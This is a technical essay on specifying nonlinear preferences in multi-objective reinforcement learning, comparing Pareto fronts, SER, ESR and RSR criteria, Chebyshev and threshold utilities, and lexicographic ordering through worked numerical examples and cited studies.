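# Specifying nonlinear preferences over several objectives for learning agents

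## Rewards with several components and what the Pareto front leaves undecided

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a number, and the environment moves to a new state, often with some randomness. Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find a way of acting that collects the largest discounted sum of rewards on average.

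*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) defines a policy, or way of acting, in its most general form, as a map from the whole history of states and actions so far to probabilities over the next action. Such a policy is history-dependent, whereas the action probabilities of a stationary policy depend only on the current state. A deterministic policy always picks a single action with certainty, while a stochastic policy may randomise. These properties combine freely. For example, a traffic light controller that always gives green to the longer queue is both stationary and deterministic. A designer can mostly ignore these distinctions in an ordinary finite MDP, because at least one deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, but that guarantee no longer holds with several objectives.

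A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from an MDP in one respect: each action yields a vector of rewards, with one component per objective. For a dam operator the components might be electricity generated, irrigation demand met and floods avoided. Over one run, or episode, the discounted reward vectors add up to the return vector

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

which is random, since the environment is random and the policy may be too. The value vector V of a policy is the expected return vector, in other words the average outcome over many episodes.

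Two vectors, unlike two numbers, often cannot be ranked. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that if one policy generates more electricity and another prevents more floods, nobody can tell which is optimal without further information about priorities. A utility function u, often called a scalarisation function in the literature, supplies that information by turning a vector into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂. A designer can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives, which turns the MOMDP into an ordinary MDP that standard algorithms solve.

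With a nonlinear utility u, the utility of the total reward generally differs from the sum of the utilities of each step's reward. Suppose u is the product of the two objectives' totals, and an undiscounted episode yields (1, 0) and then (0, 1). The total is (1, 1), with product 1, but the product at each step is 0. Some researchers still hold that a single additive reward is adequate for every task. Roijers and colleagues trace this view to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" and reply that the conversion requires someone to specify u and then build an MDP whose additive rewards reproduce it. For a nonlinear u, building that MDP can add so many states that the problem becomes intractable.

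Many engineers use a single scalar reward instead of a vector. They set a large penalty for a flood and a bonus for power, train an agent, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this process semi-blind. Doubling the reward for power need not double the power output, so the engineer is guessing, and in doing so makes a trade-off that someone else, such as a government, should decide. A scalar reward also leaves little to inspect afterwards. If a robot breaks a vase, its value function shows only that swerving would have lowered the value by, say, 3.451 units. With separate objectives, a person could see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%, and could dispute the robot's choice on those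 grounds.

Hayes and colleagues also compare two studies of a wet clutch, which a controller must engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later study examined policies obtained with several utility functions, and some of them outperformed the original. This comparison covers only one control problem, and it shows that better performance was possible than the first reward produced. A different scalar reward might also have achieved it.

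### Pareto dominance, the front and the hull

Pareto dominance lets us compare some policies without a utility function. A value vector v Pareto-dominates v′ if it is at least as large in every component and strictly larger in at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies whose value vectors no other available policy dominates. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, states that if the utility function u is strictly increasing in every objective, any policy that maximises u of the value vector lies on the front. Otherwise, another policy would dominate it and have higher utility, which contradicts the assumption that it maximises u.

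The convex hull is a narrower set, containing the policies that are optimal for at least one weighted sum of the objectives. In geometry, the term instead means the set of all mixtures of some points. Rodriguez-Soto's definition allows any real weights, including negative ones. A user who wants more of every objective doesn't need negative weights, so the weights below are non-negative and sum to 1.

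Now suppose the agent makes a single decision. It picks one of three actions, receives a reward vector, and the episode ends. The rewards for the three actions are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with no randomness. Each of the three deterministic policies therefore gives the same return in every episode, so its return vector equals its value vector.

None of the three dominates another. The policy with (4, 4) scores lower than (10, 0) on the first objective and higher on the second, and the reverse holds against (0, 10). All three are therefore on the Pareto front, as long as only deterministic policies are available.

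With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the policies (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Since w and 1 − w cannot both be below one half, one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise (4, 4). But a user who cares only about whichever objective comes out worse would rank the compromise first, because it has utility 4 and each extreme has utility 0. An engineer therefore cannot find this user's preferred policy by tuning the weights.

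The same pattern appears with less lopsided numbers in Röpke's traffic light example, where the components are negative delay in minutes and a safety score out of 10. Three of the settings give (−10, 9), (−8, 7) and (−9, 7.5). None dominates another, but the midpoint of the first two is (−9, 8), which has the same delay as the third and a higher safety score, so the third does not maximize any weighted sum.

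### What randomisation changes

Suppose the agent may flip a fair coin to choose between the first two actions. Half of its episodes return (10, 0) and half return (0, 10), so its value vector is (5, 5). This dominates (4, 4), so the compromise is no longer on the Pareto front. The same holds for any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 of taking the first action, because the average return is then at least 4 on both objectives and more than 4 on at least one.

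So whether (4, 4) belongs to the front depends on which policies the user will accept. Röpke notes that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability, and that the front can then have concave regions, where points like (4, 4) lie.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that, when policies can randomise, the attainable value vectors form a closed convex polytope (a polygon when there are two objectives), and that deterministic policies can attain its corners. The Pareto front lies on the polytope's boundary, and stationary policies are enough to construct the front.

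A policy's occupancy measure is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, and each component of the value vector is a sum of rewards weighted by these numbers. The value vector is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, and because a linear map turns a polytope into a polytope, the achievable value vectors also form one. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes the corresponding result for problems that use the long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted sum, where the Pareto front is a continuous surface made of flat pieces.

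In the example, the polytope is a triangle with corners (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The compromise, (4, 4), is still a corner, but it faces the origin and is not on the Pareto front. The front is the opposite edge, which consists of the points (10p, 10(1 − p)) for p between 0 and 1.

*Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that, in general, the Pareto front and the convex hull are the same set when policies may be stochastic. Even so, weighted sums are not sufficient, as the scores show.

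| Policy | Value vector | Score, w = 0.2 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (10, 0) | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Second action | (0, 10) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Third action | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin between first and second | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The coin flip is optimal only at w = 0.5, where it ties with both extremes and every other point on the edge. At w = 0.51 the unique optimum is (10, 0), and at w = 0.49 it is (0, 10). A weighted sum over a polytope always attains its maximum at a corner, and a point between corners can at best tie with it. A standard solver run with equal weights will typically return a deterministic policy, which here is one of the extremes. A user whose utility is the worse of the two average outcomes then gets 0 instead of the 5 that the coin flip would give, even though the coin flip is also optimal at those weights.

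### Why the front is not yet an answer

Even a perfectly computed front leaves the decision-maker to choose among its policies, and there may be too many to compare. The edge in the example contains infinitely many. Röpke describes the usual remedy, an approximate front with tolerance τ, which is a set such that every point on the true front has a member within τ of it on every objective. For the example's edge, a tolerance of 1 requires five policies and a tolerance of 0.1 requires fifty. That is manageable with two objectives, but the number needed grows as objectives are added, and Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis of the purchase of a single tank that considers about seventeen objectives. Forbidding randomisation makes the set finite but not necessarily small, since twenty states with two actions each allow more than a million deterministic stationary policies.

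Dominance removes the policies that nobody who wants more of every objective would pick, but by definition it cannot rank those that remain. To choose among them, someone still has to say how much of one objective is worth giving up for another, which was the original difficulty.

The front also compares only averages, a limitation that is easier to miss. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the front is defined by expected returns, so it suits users who apply their utility to average outcomes (the SER criterion) but not necessarily those who apply it to each episode and then average (ESR). The coin-flip policy averages (5, 5), but no single episode produces that return. A user who needs some of both objectives in every episode gets no utility from (10, 0) or (0, 10), and so none from a coin flip between them, but gets 4 from (4, 4) every time. The best policy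 for this user is therefore (4, 4), which the front excludes when randomisation is allowed.

### Starting from the front or from the user

Roijers and colleagues distinguish two approaches to a MOMDP. The axiomatic approach assumes that the solution is the Pareto front, so an algorithm computes the front and the user picks a policy from it. The utility-based approach derives the solution from what is known or assumed about the user's utility function u, which kinds of policy the user will accept, and whether the user needs one policy or several. The resulting solution is sometimes the Pareto front but often something smaller.

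The axiomatic approach is attractive because nobody has to write down a utility function. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the utility-based approach needs a closed-form function known in advance. People find such functions hard to produce. Roijers and colleagues imagine a planner who must put a number on the loss of a beautiful view to a new train line, or a legislature whose members want different things. They also cite a finding from decision analysis that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives.

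But the objection seems to apply only to the version of the utility-based approach that trains a single policy for a single formula. Roijers and colleagues allow the utility function to stay implicit in the user's thinking, and Röpke assumes only that the user chooses among options according to some underlying utility. When u is partly known, an algorithm can prepare several policies and let the user pick. The cases of the planner and the legislature are good reasons to show people real options, but they don't show that those options must be the whole front.

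In return, the utility-based approach mostly reduces the number of policies that must be computed. If the user's utility is a weighted sum with unknown weights, it is enough to compute a convex coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights. Rodriguez-Soto notes that deterministic stationary policies always suffice to build one. In the example, the two points (10, 0) and (0, 10) then replace an edge with infinitely many points. If u is fully known, one policy is enough. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) add in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that defining utility separately from the environment's rewards can let the system's user, instead of its engineers, make the final decision.

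The approach assumes that a utility function can express the preference and that some policy maximises that function. Rodriguez-Soto shows that either assumption can fail, even in problems with finitely many states and actions. Both are worth checking, but they are a poor reason to go back to computing the Pareto front. The front is sensible to present to a committee that has no formula and judges by long-run averages. Someone who can already state a nonlinear preference gains little from computing the whole front first, and may miss the best policy if the preference concerns single episodes.

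## Deciding whether utility applies to averages, episodes or single steps

Fully specifying a preference requires both a formula for the utility function u and a choice of what u applies to: the average outcome over many episodes, the outcome of each episode, or the reward at each step. When u is nonlinear, these options can lead to different best policies, so it is worth choosing one before debating the exact shape of u.

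### Three criteria

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) sets out three criteria. Here G is the return vector of an episode, rₜ is the reward vector at step t, and E is the average over episodes.

- Scalarised expected returns (SER): maximise u(E[G])
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): maximise E[u(G)]
- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR): maximise E[u(r₀) + γu(r₁) + γ²u(r₂) + …]

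SER applies the utility to the value vector, and ESR applies it to each episode's return vector before averaging. Under RSR, we apply it to each reward vector as soon as it arrives, which leaves an ordinary MDP with reward u(rₜ).

If u is a weighted sum with weights w, the three criteria are the same:

w·E[G] = E[w·G] = E[w·r₀ + γw·r₁ + γ²w·r₂ + …]

Averaging and adding over time are both linear, so a weighted sum of the objectives is the same whether the weights come before or after either operation. An engineer who has only used weighted sums has never had to choose whether utility applies to averages, episodes or single steps, which may be why people overlook the choice.

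When the utility function u is nonlinear, applying it before averaging can give a different result from applying it afterwards. Suppose a return G is 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its average is 5, and the square of that average is 25, but the average of the squares is 50. Jensen's inequality states that if u is concave, meaning that it bends downwards like a square root, then u(E[G]) is at least as large as E[u(G)]. If u is convex, like the square, the inequality is reversed.

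A product of two objectives is neither concave nor convex, but the gap has an exact form. For two random returns X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is negative when one objective tends to be high in episodes where the other is low. With a product as utility, a negative covariance lowers a policy's value under ESR but has no effect under SER.

### A best policy that is not on the Pareto front

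For the earlier choice between three actions with rewards (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), we use the utility u(x, y) = (x + 1)(y + 1). The plain product xy stays at zero whenever one objective is zero, so a user with that utility would then gain nothing from more of the other. Adding 1 to each objective makes u strictly increasing in both objectives for all the rewards in the example.

| Policy | Value vector | SER score | ESR score |
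|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (10, 0) | 11 | 11 |
| Second action | (0, 10) | 11 | 11 |
| Third action | (4, 4) | 25 | 25 |
| Fair coin between first and second | (5, 5) | 36 | 11 |

The coin flip scores 6 × 6 = 36 on its average return, but each episode is worth 11. The gap of 25 comes from the covariance, which is −25. The other three policies return the same vector every time, so they have no gap.

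The coin flip is the best policy under SER, but the third action is best under ESR. Randomising cannot improve on the third action under ESR, because the ESR score of a mixture of actions is the average of their scores.

So the ESR-optimal policy is off the Pareto front, as it was for the user who needed some of both objectives in every episode, but here u is strictly increasing. Every policy on the front scores 11 under ESR, so a user who computes the front exactly and picks the best policy on it by ESR gets 11 instead of 25. The guarantee that the front contains the best policy for any strictly increasing u applies only to SER.

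Forbidding the agent to randomise preserves the front in this example but not in general, because the environment may be random too. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* describes a patient who wants to balance efficacy and comfort, with utility equal to their product. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). On average, A gives (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B. But A has an expected utility of 0, and B has 0.2025. The patient will probably go through treatment only once, and so should choose B. Adding 1 to each objective, as above, narrows the gap, but B still has the higher expected utility, at 2.1025 compared with 2 for A.

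Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give an almost identical example. Their utility is the sum of the logarithms of the objectives, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the objectives. A fair mixture of the two extreme actions is best under SER, while a middle action that no weighted sum selects is best under ESR. They also trained agents on a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers, with one objective per group. Over 100 episodes, the agent trained for ESR consistently served both groups within each episode. The agent trained for SER served only one group per episode, but the group varied, so service was balanced only on average. In a maze task with three objectives, SER gave higher average returns and ESR gave returns that varied much less between episodes.

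Whether ESR favours cautious choices depends on u. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, compare two lotteries using the convex utility x₁² + x₂². The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. Under SER the first lottery has the higher utility, 18 against 12.02. Under ESR the second does, 19.4 against 19, because of its small chance of a very large return. The second lottery averages (1.9, 2.9) and the first (3, 3), so here too the ESR choice is off the front, this time because the user likes gambles.

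RSR and ESR coincide in the three-action example because each episode has a single step. Having the agent choose among the same three actions twice, without discounting, separates them.

| Policy over two steps | SER score | ESR score | RSR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third action twice | 81 | 81 | 50 |
| First action, then second | 121 | 121 | 22 |
| Fair coin at each step | 121 | 71 | 22 |

If one action gives rewards of (10, 0) and another gives (0, 10), taking each once gives a total of (10, 10), which is excellent for someone who wants balance in the episode's total. Someone who needs balance at every step would rather have (4, 4) twice. Choosing between the first two actions by independent coin flips is as good as alternating under scalarised expected returns (SER), which applies utility to the average return over episodes. It is worse under expected scalarised returns (ESR), which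 applies utility to each episode's return, because half of the episodes use the same action twice and end at (20, 0) or (0, 20).

### Questions that settle the choice

The usual advice is to use SER for a policy that runs many times and ESR for one that runs once. Rodriguez-Soto gives the examples of a commuter and a patient. A navigation system picks the commuter's route every day, and the commuter mainly wants a low average travel time over months or years, so SER fits. ESR fits the patient, who may have only one opportunity to choose a treatment, with no later runs to average out a bad result.

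However, repetition alone does not justify SER. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a user who wants a car to meet a minimum level of both speed and comfort. Suppose the car maximises speed for the first half of the year and comfort for the second. Its yearly averages are good on both objectives, so it scores well under SER, yet the user never has a satisfactory day. ESR is the right criterion here, even though the car runs many times for the same person, because a comfortable day in July does not make up for an uncomfortable one in January. Deschamps and colleagues therefore reserve SER for cases in which runs can compensate for each other. SER suits the commuter if ten minutes saved on Monday make up for ten minutes lost on Tuesday, but not if the commuter loses pay for each late arrival.

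The choice between SER and ESR also depends on who benefits from the repeated runs. A hospital may use one treatment policy for thousands of patients, but each patient experiences only one run. If half the patients get efficacy without comfort and the other half get comfort without efficacy, the hospital's averages look balanced even though no patient has a balanced outcome. When each objective is a different person's welfare, choosing between SER and ESR means choosing between fairness in people's prospects (ex ante) and fairness in their outcomes (ex post).

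Sometimes an outside rule determines which criterion to use. In the same paper as the lotteries, Hayes and colleagues describe a power plant under pollution regulations. If the city limits emissions over a whole year, a clean day can offset a dirty one, and they recommend SER. If the city fines the plant for every day above a limit, they recommend ESR. Both recommendations treat each day as an episode. If the designer makes the episode a year long, the yearly limit calls for ESR and the daily fine calls for RSR. The criterion is therefore ambiguous until the episode length is specified.

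RSR fits when the harm is complete within a single step. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises nonlinearly with the force of each impact. These risks add up over time, but many gentle bumps never amount to one violent crash, and a utility applied to the total force would wrongly treat the two as equivalent.

Hayes and colleagues point out that most research on several objectives uses SER. Someone who picks a ready-made algorithm for a nonlinear utility may therefore adopt SER without deciding to.

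### Between one run and very many

SER is exact only for an infinite number of runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study finite numbers of runs. Their objective averages the outcomes of n runs, applies the utility to that average, and takes the expectation. With n = 1 the objective corresponds to ESR, and as n grows it approaches SER. They apply the utility to how often the agent visits each state instead of to return vectors, but the same reasoning applies to return vectors.

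In the three-action example, the coin flip scores 36 − 25/n on this objective, which is 11 for one run, 23.5 for two and about 27.7 for three. The third action always scores 25, so the coin flip is better from three runs onwards. Three runs can therefore be "many", provided that the user cares only about their average. A user who can plan across runs doesn't need the coin, since taking the first action in one run and the second in the next gives an average of exactly (5, 5), worth 36, after two runs.

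Mutti and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimised for infinitely many runs but only n take place, the resulting loss is, with high probability, at most proportional to 1/√n. The bound also grows with episode length and the number of states. This is a worst-case bound, so the loss on a particular problem may be far smaller. The possible loss is greatest when n is small, for example when engineers train a robot in simulation over many episodes and then judge it by a single real-world run. In *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (2023), the same group argues that most applications need excellent performance over a handful of runs or just one, which would make SER a riskier default than its popularity suggests.

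### Several timescales in one problem

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can contain nonlinear effects on several timescales at once, so one of the three criteria alone may not fit. Their example is a small company whose three employees share three tasks involving toxic substances. A high dose can injure someone within a day, moderate doses can accumulate to a harmful amount over a month, and low exposure can do damage over years. They assign RSR to the daily harm, ESR to the monthly harm and SER to the long-term harm.

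In a small simulation of this problem, an agent assigns one employee to each task every day, and an episode lasts 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and employees 1, 2 and 3 have skill levels of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.2. An employee's daily dose is the toxicity of the task times one minus the employee's skill, plus noise. The most toxic task thus exposes employee 1 to about 17.5 units a day, employee 2 to 28 and employee 3 to 56.

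Each utility is a sum of sigmoids, one per employee. Sigmoids are S-shaped curves, and here they fall from 1 at low doses to 0 at high doses. The daily curve falls to one half at a dose of 25, and the monthly curve at a total of 400. ESR applies the monthly curve to each month's totals, and SER applies it to the average totals.

Mertens and colleagues used a different algorithm for each criterion. For the combined objective, they multiplied the three utilities, after averaging the daily one over the month. They trained on this objective with an evolutionary method, which samples many policies and shifts its search towards those that score well. Each experiment used three random seeds.

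The RSR agent rarely switched employees and kept them on the tasks that matched their skills. The ESR agent rotated them so that all three ended near the monthly threshold of 400, although some sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER agent rotated employees 1 and 2 to keep them below the threshold but gave the heaviest exposure to employee 3, the least experienced. The agent trained on the combined objective also rotated employees but put employee 3 on the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent did.

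Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company cannot keep everyone safe on all timescales and needs more staff or better protection, which an employer who looked only at ESR or RSR might miss. But the schedules can be checked with their formulas, which give the following scores when the noise is left out.

| Schedule | Monthly doses of employees 1, 2 and 3 | Daily utility (average) | Monthly utility | Product of the three utilities |
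|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on the task that matches their skill | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Employee 3 always does the most toxic task, employee 1 the middle one | 188, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |
| All three at exactly 400 | 400, 400, 400 | at most 3 | 1.50 | at most 6.8 |

Without noise, every month under a fixed schedule is the same, so the monthly utility is the same under ESR and SER. Sacrificing employee 3 gives a utility of 1.98, while keeping everyone at 400 gives only 1.50. The rotation that the ESR agent learned therefore seems suboptimal under ESR, and employee 3 was probably treated more mildly because of the training algorithm, not the criterion. The evolutionary method also seems to have missed its optimum, since never switching scores 10.9 on the combined objective and the sacrifice scores 7.9. Noise would change these figures somewhat.

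The sacrifice is attractive because the monthly utility curve is almost flat far above 400, so further exposure barely lowers employee 3's term, while the other two employees gain. Multiplying the three timescales was meant to work like a logical "and", so that failure on any one would ruin the total. But each factor is a sum over employees, so it stays near 2 when the company sacrifices one employee.

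The experiment shows that standard algorithms can produce very different schedules when the utility applies at different timescales. However, each criterion was paired with its own algorithm, so we cannot determine how much of the difference is due to the criterion. Three seeds on one invented workplace are also too little evidence to judge how common such problems are. Mertens and colleagues present the experiments, which come from a workshop paper, as an illustrative proof of concept. Their case for combining timescales rests more on examples such as radiation therapy, where each session must spare the surrounding organs while the total dose must kill the tumour. Similarly, the costs of a company that fills orders depend on the average completion time, but a few very long waits can ruin its reputation.

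Kim and colleagues fill part of this gap. Their objective has the form G(E[F(R)]), where R is an episode's return vector, F computes one or more utilities from it, and G combines the averages of those utilities. (G is a function here, not the return vector.) The objective is SER if F leaves the return unchanged and ESR if G adds up its inputs. When both are nonlinear, a designer can state one preference about single episodes and another about the long run. In one test, a simulated walking robot with a utility for movement relative to energy use often collapsed when the setting put too much emphasis on saving energy. The collapses stopped after Kim and colleagues added a second utility that penalised safety returns close to a threshold.

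The same formula can account for harm within a single step if a designer adds the utility of each step's reward to the reward vector as another component, as Mertens and colleagues describe for RSR. The toxic-exposure objective could then be written as one G(E[F(R)]). However, Kim and colleagues' training method assumes that G is concave, and a sum of sigmoids is not. The company could therefore state its preference in this form, but the method would not be guaranteed to find the best schedule.

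## Choosing a criterion from targets, thresholds and priorities

After deciding what the utility applies to, a designer has to write down the utility function u. Many people find it easier to name a target, a minimum or an order of importance than to set weights. For example, a user may understand a threshold of zero for car crashes better than a weight of −1.5 (Malerba and Mannion, 2021, *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*).

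### Distance to a reference point

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from a reference point z, which is an outcome the user would ideally like. It scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from z:

u(v) = −maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)

Chebyshev scalarisation suits a user who cares only about whichever objective is furthest from its target. With reference (10, 10) and both weights equal to 1, the policies (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) score −10, −10 and −6, so the compromise wins. If the weights sum to 1, it wins whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, whereas no weighted sum selects it. Under SER, the coin flip between the extremes again does even better. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that Chebyshev scalarisation can capture every Pareto-optimal solution, but they don't consider it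 easy for users to write down.

The result depends heavily on the reference point. With z at (10, 4), the scores become −4, −10 and −6, and (10, 0) wins. The units matter just as much. If an engineer records the second objective in units a tenth of the size, the outcomes become (10, 0), (0, 100) and (4, 40), and a reference point of (10, 10) becomes (10, 100). The largest shortfalls are now 100, 10 and 60, so (0, 100) wins, even though only the units have changed. Engineers often divide each shortfall by the range between the best and worst values on that objective. This removes the dependence on units, but the ranges then act as weights, and including one terrible policy can widen a range and change the winner.

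Taking the maximum also creates ties. With reference (10, 10), policies worth (4, 9) and (4, 4) both score −6, even though the first is better on one objective and equal on the other. The augmented version breaks such ties by also subtracting the total shortfall multiplied by a small constant ρ. With ρ = 0.01, (4, 9) scores −6.07 and (4, 4) scores −6.12.

*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization* replaces the maximum with a differentiable approximation:

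u(v) = −μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)/μ)

μ controls the smoothing, and the smooth formula approaches the ordinary one as μ approaches 0. According to *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), the smooth version is much easier to optimise with gradients, because the maximum in the ordinary formula has a kink wherever the worst objective changes. The smooth version also breaks the tie. With μ = 1, (4, 9) scores −6.01 and (4, 4) scores −6.69. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, the smooth version finds all Pareto-optimal policies and excludes policies that survive only because of such ties.

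Both repairs behave like the weighted sum if a designer sets ρ or μ too high. In the example, the extremes beat (4, 4) once ρ exceeds 2 or μ exceeds about 12. Neither repair makes the result less dependent on the reference point or the units.

Malerba and Mannion test a related utility that depends only on the direction of the target vector t. For non-negative returns it equals |t| · minᵢ(rᵢ/tᵢ), where |t| is the length of t. The targets (1, 1) and (10, 10) therefore give identical scores, and the utility keeps rising after the agent reaches the target, which would surprise a user who thinks of a target as "enough".

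### Thresholds and constraints

Suppose the user needs at least 4 on the first objective and, subject to that, wants as much of the second as possible:

maximise V₂ subject to V₁ ≥ 4

Of the three actions, (10, 0) and (4, 4) satisfy the constraint, and (4, 4) is better on the second objective. But an agent that may randomise can take (10, 0) 40% of the time and (0, 10) 60% of the time. Its average return is (4, 6), which satisfies the constraint under SER and is better than (4, 4), although 60% of its episodes return 0 on the first objective. That may be acceptable for an annual quota but not for a minimum dose of medicine.

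A user who cares about single episodes has to constrain them directly, for example by requiring a return of at least 4 on the first objective with probability 0.95. The best policy then takes the third action 95% of the time and the second action 5% of the time, and averages 4.3 on the second objective. The user could instead constrain the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst episodes, making up a chosen fraction of the total. The worst half of episodes under the 40:60 mixture average 0 on the first objective, so this constraint would also rule out that mixture.

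A hard constraint may be stricter than the user intends. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that can either carry on as usual or commit most of its workforce to risky exploration, which might leave it unable to fulfil its contracts. If the designer makes fulfilling the contracts a hard constraint, the agent will never risk a breach to explore, even though the managers might accept one for a large enough payoff. Vamplew and colleagues instead subtract the contractual penalty for a breach plus an estimate h of the damage to the company's reputation. Since nobody knows h, they propose learning a policy for each of several values and letting the managers choose one.

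A designer can also write thresholds into the utility function, but "I need 4 of each" has at least two translations. Malerba and Mannion define a threshold utility, which counts an objective only if it reaches its threshold, and a dual threshold utility, which stops counting an objective beyond its threshold. With thresholds of 4 and weights of 1, they give these scores:

| Policy | Counts only from 4 upwards | Counts only up to 4 |
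|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 4 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 8 |
| (3.9, 3.9) | 0 | 7.8 |

Only the capped version selects the compromise. The uncapped version selects an extreme, because its utility keeps rising after an objective passes its threshold, and it gives no utility to a near miss on both objectives.

The capped version was harder to learn in Malerba and Mannion's experiments. They trained agents to collect coloured items in a small grid world, with a different utility function in each episode. In 31% of test episodes, agents with the medium-sized network trained on capped utilities reached an outcome that no agent's outcome dominated, compared with 14% for agents trained on weighted sums. But these outcomes were right for the current utility function only 39% of the time, compared with 62% for the weighted-sum agents. The agents trained on capped utilities had learned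 more varied behaviour but did not reliably match it to the utility function they were given. The tests used one fixed layout, and Malerba and Mannion suggest that more tuning of the training settings could help.

### Absolute priorities

Sometimes a user wants one objective to take absolute priority over another. A lexicographic order does this by comparing options on the first objective and using the second only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot must obey humans unless this conflicts with protecting them.

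In the three-action example, this order selects (10, 0). It also ranks (10.001, 0) above (10, 1,000,000), because the second objective counts only when outcomes tie exactly on the first. No finite exchange rate between the objectives can express this for all outcomes, and Rodriguez-Soto notes that no utility function can represent the lexicographic order. In a random environment, two policies rarely have exactly the same average on any objective, so lower priorities may never affect the choice. Few users who call safety their "top priority" would give up all performance for an immeasurably small gain in safety.

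Designers commonly relax the order in two ways. With slack, the designer keeps every policy within a set distance of the best value on the first objective, then chooses among them by the second. With a threshold, all values at or above a chosen level τ₁ count as equal. This method, called thresholded lexicographic ordering, compares min(v₁, τ₁) first and then compares v₂ if there is a tie. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, slack means taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible journey, and a threshold means arriving within 30 minutes.

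A slack of 6, a threshold of 4 and the constraint V₁ ≥ 4 all select (4, 4) from the original three actions. Their selections can differ when the available actions change, as the following table shows for deterministic policies.

| Available actions | Constraint V₁ ≥ 4 | Threshold of 4 | Slack of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| The same three and (11, −1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (10, 0) |
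| (3, 0), (2, 9) | None | (3, 0) | (2, 9) |

Adding (11, −1) raises the best value on the first objective to 11, so (4, 4) falls outside the slack and (10, 0) wins, even though the agent does not take the added option. In the last row, no action meets the minimum. The constraint therefore selects nothing, while the thresholded order selects the action that comes closest, giving up 9 on the second objective. Slack can be set without knowing what is attainable, but here it is so large that the first objective hardly matters.

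### Learning a lexicographic policy

Gábor and colleagues proposed a lexicographic learning algorithm in 1998. Skalse and colleagues extended it to modern methods and proved convergence. For each objective, their value-based algorithm estimates a Q-value, the expected discounted return after taking a given action in a given state. In each state, it keeps the actions whose Q-value for the top objective is within a tolerance τ of the best. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way for each lower-priority objective in turn.

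The algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards and learning rates meet the usual conditions, and τ is smaller than every gap between the values of two actions. These gaps presumably exclude exact ties, because any tie would otherwise violate the condition on τ, and ties are when lower priorities should matter. Skalse and colleagues concede that this condition is strong and that designers generally cannot know the smallest gap in advance.

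For larger tolerances τ, the eventual loss on the top objective is provably at most τ/(1 − γ). A tolerance of 0.1 with γ = 0.99 therefore allows a loss of up to 10, since the agent may give up a little at every step. A user who wants to sacrifice at most 0.1 in total cannot just set the tolerance to 0.1.

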